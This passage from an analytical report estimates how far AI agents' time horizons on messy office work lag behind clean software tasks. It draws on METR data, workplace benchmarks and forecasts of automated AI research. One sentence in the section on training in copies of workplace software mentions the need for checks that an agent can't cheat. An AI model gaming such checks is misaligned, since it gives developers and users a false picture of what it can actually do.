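| Correcting for noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for the best models, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Treating no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
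| Counting people's failed attempts | 28–47% higher |

Errors in METR's estimates of task length raise the longest time horizons, because the tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be ones METR overestimated. METR found that a researcher's estimate was within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. When METR (2026) enlarged the task set in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Faisal reports that most human times in the November set are also estimates.

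A better record on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated time horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks.

METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. That is a particular problem for office work, because a set with more messy tasks might give quite different time horizons.

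### Turning a gap into a delay

Suppose horizons on clean tasks are k times as long as those on messy tasks, and both double every D months. The messy horizon has to double log2(k) times to reach today's clean horizon, so the delay is

D × log2(k).

If k is 8, for example, the messy horizon has to double three times, which takes about 11 months when D is 3.6.

In July 2025, METR found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, which puts visual computer use 19 to 24 months behind. The table adds newer ratios.

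| Comparison | Ratio | Delay if D is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Software and computer use, July 2025 | 40 to 100 | 19 to 24 months |
| METR's 27 hours and the rough 21-minute horizon on OSWorld, 2026 | About 80 | 23 months |
| METR-based estimate and real tasks at Google, 80% success | 41 | 19 months |
| METR-based estimate and real tasks at OpenAI, 80% success | 33 | 18 months |
| METR's 27 hours and real tasks at OpenAI, 50% success | About 12 | 13 months |

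The two ratios at 80% success come from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam, an author and investor, used data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks that would take about 9 minutes. He inferred the models' clean horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models' general ability, rather than from direct measurements by METR.

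The delay depends more on the doubling time than on the ratio. If METR's horizons for clean tasks were 2.3 times too long and those for messy tasks were correct, the delay would be only about four months shorter. With a doubling time of seven months, ratios of 40 to 100 would mean a delay of 37 to 47 months.

The calculation has two larger weaknesses. The ratio of 40 to 100 dates from 2025 and covers only the use of screens. The formula also assumes that both horizons double equally fast. If clean horizons double every Dc months and messy ones every Dm months, a ratio that starts at k0 becomes, after t months,

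k0 × 2^(t(1/Dc − 1/Dm)).

Assume that agents' time horizons are 80 times longer on clean tasks than on messy ones, and that clean horizons double every 3.6 months. If messy horizons double every seven months, the ratio grows to about 246 in a year, and agents need 44 months to reach today's clean horizon on messy tasks. If messy horizons double every three months, the ratio falls to about 50 in a year but takes more than nine years to reach 1. Companies would benefit much sooner, because an agent that can do a whole day's messy work is useful even if it can do a month's clean work.

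### Whether workplace scores have kept pace

The workplace scores offer a rough test of the equal-rates assumption. On METR's curve, the odds of success on a task, p/(1 − p), are proportional to the horizon raised to the power β. When a score on the same tasks rises from p1 to p2, the horizon therefore grows by a factor of

[(p2/(1 − p2)) / (p1/(1 − p1))]^(1/β).

In METR's 2025 data, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which gives a 1/β of about 1.16. The last column below uses that value.

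| Test | Period | Best or reported score | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | July 2025 to August 2026 | 43.9% to 86.0% | 3.5 months |
| OpenAI's own research tasks of 2 to 4 hours | March to October 2026 | 23% to 46% | 4 months |
| TheAgentCompany | 2024 to 2026 | 24% to 50.6% | Roughly 9 months |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | July to December 2026 | 51% to 51.1% | No clear growth |

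Agents' time horizons for using a screen have grown about as fast as their horizons for clean software tasks, but seem to have stayed about two years behind. The OSWorld horizon was around 21 minutes in August 2026. METR's software horizon would have passed 21 minutes sometime in 2024, since it was about an hour in March 2025.

The top score on EnterpriseOps-Gym, which tests agents on business rules, hardly changed between July and December. If the benchmark's horizon had doubled every 3.6 months, the score should have risen from 51% to about 70%. Faulty tasks could explain part of the difference, but an error in the curve is unlikely to explain it.

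The figure for TheAgentCompany is the least reliable, because both the benchmark and the agent's interface changed between the two results. When given a tool catalogue instead of a terminal, the newer model did no better than the 2024 one.

Scores on the Remote Labor Index rose faster than any of these in 2026, but they don't translate into a time horizon because agents did no worse on longer projects.

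The gap therefore seems to be closing faster for some kinds of mess than for others. Agents are getting better at handling awkward screens about as fast as they are getting better at clean tasks. They have shown no similar improvement with dense business rules yet, but the evidence is limited to five months of results from one benchmark.

### Training in copies of workplace software

AI developers can try to narrow the gap by training models in copies of workplace software, such as those ServiceNow built for its benchmarks. The practice attempts needn't cost much. At the prices Artificial Analysis measured on EnterpriseOps-Gym, a million attempts would cost about $930,000 with Claude Fable 5 or $10,000 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Building the copies and writing checks that an agent can't cheat is likely to be harder, because it takes people who know how companies use the software.

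Learning to use forms and lists in a copy of ServiceNow should help an agent at any company that uses ServiceNow. The agent may also pick up habits that help everywhere, such as rereading a record after changing it. But it can't learn the rule that takes away the designer's secure phone, because that rule exists at only one company and an administrator may rewrite it next month. Xu and colleagues use "work openness" to mean how much of the relevant information and rules an agent has to discover while it works. Training on a fixed copy reduces how much the agent has to discover about the product, but it still has to discover each company's rules on the job.

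An agent could instead learn how to discover rules. To teach that, developers would have to change the simulated company's rules between attempts. If the rules stayed the same, training would reward the agent for memorising them.

Some evidence suggests that training gains spread unevenly, even within programming. Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures of AI ability and found it on three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which models have no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that set-up, but warns that it has only about a year of earlier data on WeirdML V2 and could have missed a modest speed-up.

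If agents improve mainly on software similar to what they are trained on, popular products will become easier for them long before a company's in-house inventory system does.

### Opening software to agents

Software vendors and their customers can close part of the gap without waiting for better models. The table gives a rough estimate of how much. It converts the results of the experiments on single sources of difficulty into months of model progress, using METR's curve and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

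| Change | Success rate before and after | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| A general API command instead of a narrow tool catalogue | 39.2% to 79.2% | 11 months |
| Logs of what hidden workflows changed | 4% to 30% | 14 months |
| Everything the customer knows, in the first message | 43.3% to 70.0% | 7 months |
| The right documents at the start | 43.3% to 50.0% | Under 2 months |

These equivalents are rough, because they assume that office tasks follow METR's curve and because the last three rows come from sets of only 50 tasks. The 14-month figure is especially uncertain because it starts from just two successes. Even so, a company that gives its agent proper API access this year may gain about as much as one that waits until late next year for a better model.

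A vendor can make the API change for all its customers at once. An official connection for agents isn't enough if it is incomplete, as the publicly available ServiceNow catalogue was. Logs are harder to provide, and the vendor can't supply facts that only the customer or a colleague knows.

Improvements like these raise an agent's success rate once and reduce the ratio of clean to messy horizons, but they don't make messy horizons double faster afterwards. They can also make an agent more dangerous, because an intruder who takes over its account gets the same easy access.

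### Forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, now relies less on time horizons for its forecasts. Its original model used them to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon on test tasks an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Because real work is messier than test tasks, a model might complete very long test tasks and still be unable to take over an engineer's job.

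They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, which is how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies. They assume uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. If engineers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI and the extra half doubled every six months, they would work twice as fast after six months and three times as fast after a year. Because uplift comes from real work, it already includes whatever time people lose to missing context and awkward systems.

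In November, the project brought its forecasts forward sharply, shortly after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report that METR guessed AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, which would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, all the forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

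If they are right, the delay for messy work would shrink even if the ratio stayed at 40 to 100. A doubling time of 1.8 months on both kinds of task would cut the delay to 10 to 12 months.

The forecast relies heavily on research at one AI company, where conditions are unusually favourable for agents. METR's range for the speed-up was also wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Progress in 2025 was also slower than the project predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

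Several forecasters, however, had expected much less acceleration than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner than he did before, but he is less sure than the AI Futures Project that progress will then keep accelerating. More research labour may be of limited use without enough computing power to run the experiments. Even without that acceleration, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

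Cotra, who works at METR, revised her forecast in the same direction much earlier in the year. In January 2026, her median guess for the best software horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40. By March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she expected more than 100 hours. In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is closer to her January guess. However, METR measured this on new tasks, and she had doubted that METR could write tasks long enough to show the true figure.

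Her forecast depends on how well the work is specified. She thought agents already had horizons of over 100 hours on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a compiler. At the time, the estimate from METR's ordinary software tasks was 12 hours. So even within software, vaguer instructions seemed to shorten the horizon by a factor of eight or more.

Cotra also suggests that time horizons may stop meaning much beyond a few weeks. Most year-long projects are collections of shorter tasks, so agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents managing others. She doubts this will fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that the tickets don't capture. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Agents could make up for some of this by keeping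 far more detailed records than people have the patience for.

### Reasons to expect slower progress on messy work

Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening, contrary to the assumption that it is fixed. His evidence is that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Faisal reports that Naam finds the gap has roughly tripled since June.

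OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to the rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, only a little slower than METR's trend, but the 80% horizon rose by less than a third in seven months. If the clean 80% horizon doubled every 3.6 months over the same period, the 80% gap would have tripled. The 80% figures are extrapolated from tasks many times longer, so they could be quite inaccurate, although the October figure matches Naam's.

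On this evidence, agents are getting much better at sometimes completing long pieces of real work, but are hardly becoming more dependable on short ones. This unreliability is a problem for a company that wants to stop checking its agent's orders, but it offers little protection against an intruder who can tolerate failed attempts.

Agents may fall short partly because some of the tasks are impossible. If a tenth of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If a fifth are impossible, even a perfect agent would reach only 80%. METR removes broken tasks from its tests when it finds them, but nobody does the same for researchers' requests.

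Another reason for doubt is that reinforcement learning works best with quick feedback. An AI developer can test a million bug fixes in a day, but has to wait until the end of the financial year to see whether a purchasing decision still looks sensible. If messy work depends mostly on judgements like this, agents' horizons should grow more slowly on messy work than on clean work for as long as developers rely on fast feedback.

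Progress on clean tasks may slow too. *METR Time Horizons*, an early-2026 analysis, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, because spending on reinforcement learning can rise very quickly only while it is a small part of total spending on computing power. METR's November estimate is the same tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by then. If growth does slow, the delay for messy work will lengthen even if the ratio stays the same.

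EnterpriseOps-Gym could help settle the question in 2027. If horizons on its tasks double every 3.6 months from now on, the best score should reach about 88% by December 2027, or about 74% if they double every seven months. If the score is still near 51%, and experienced staff can do the tasks that the models fail, the sceptics will have been right about this kind of work.
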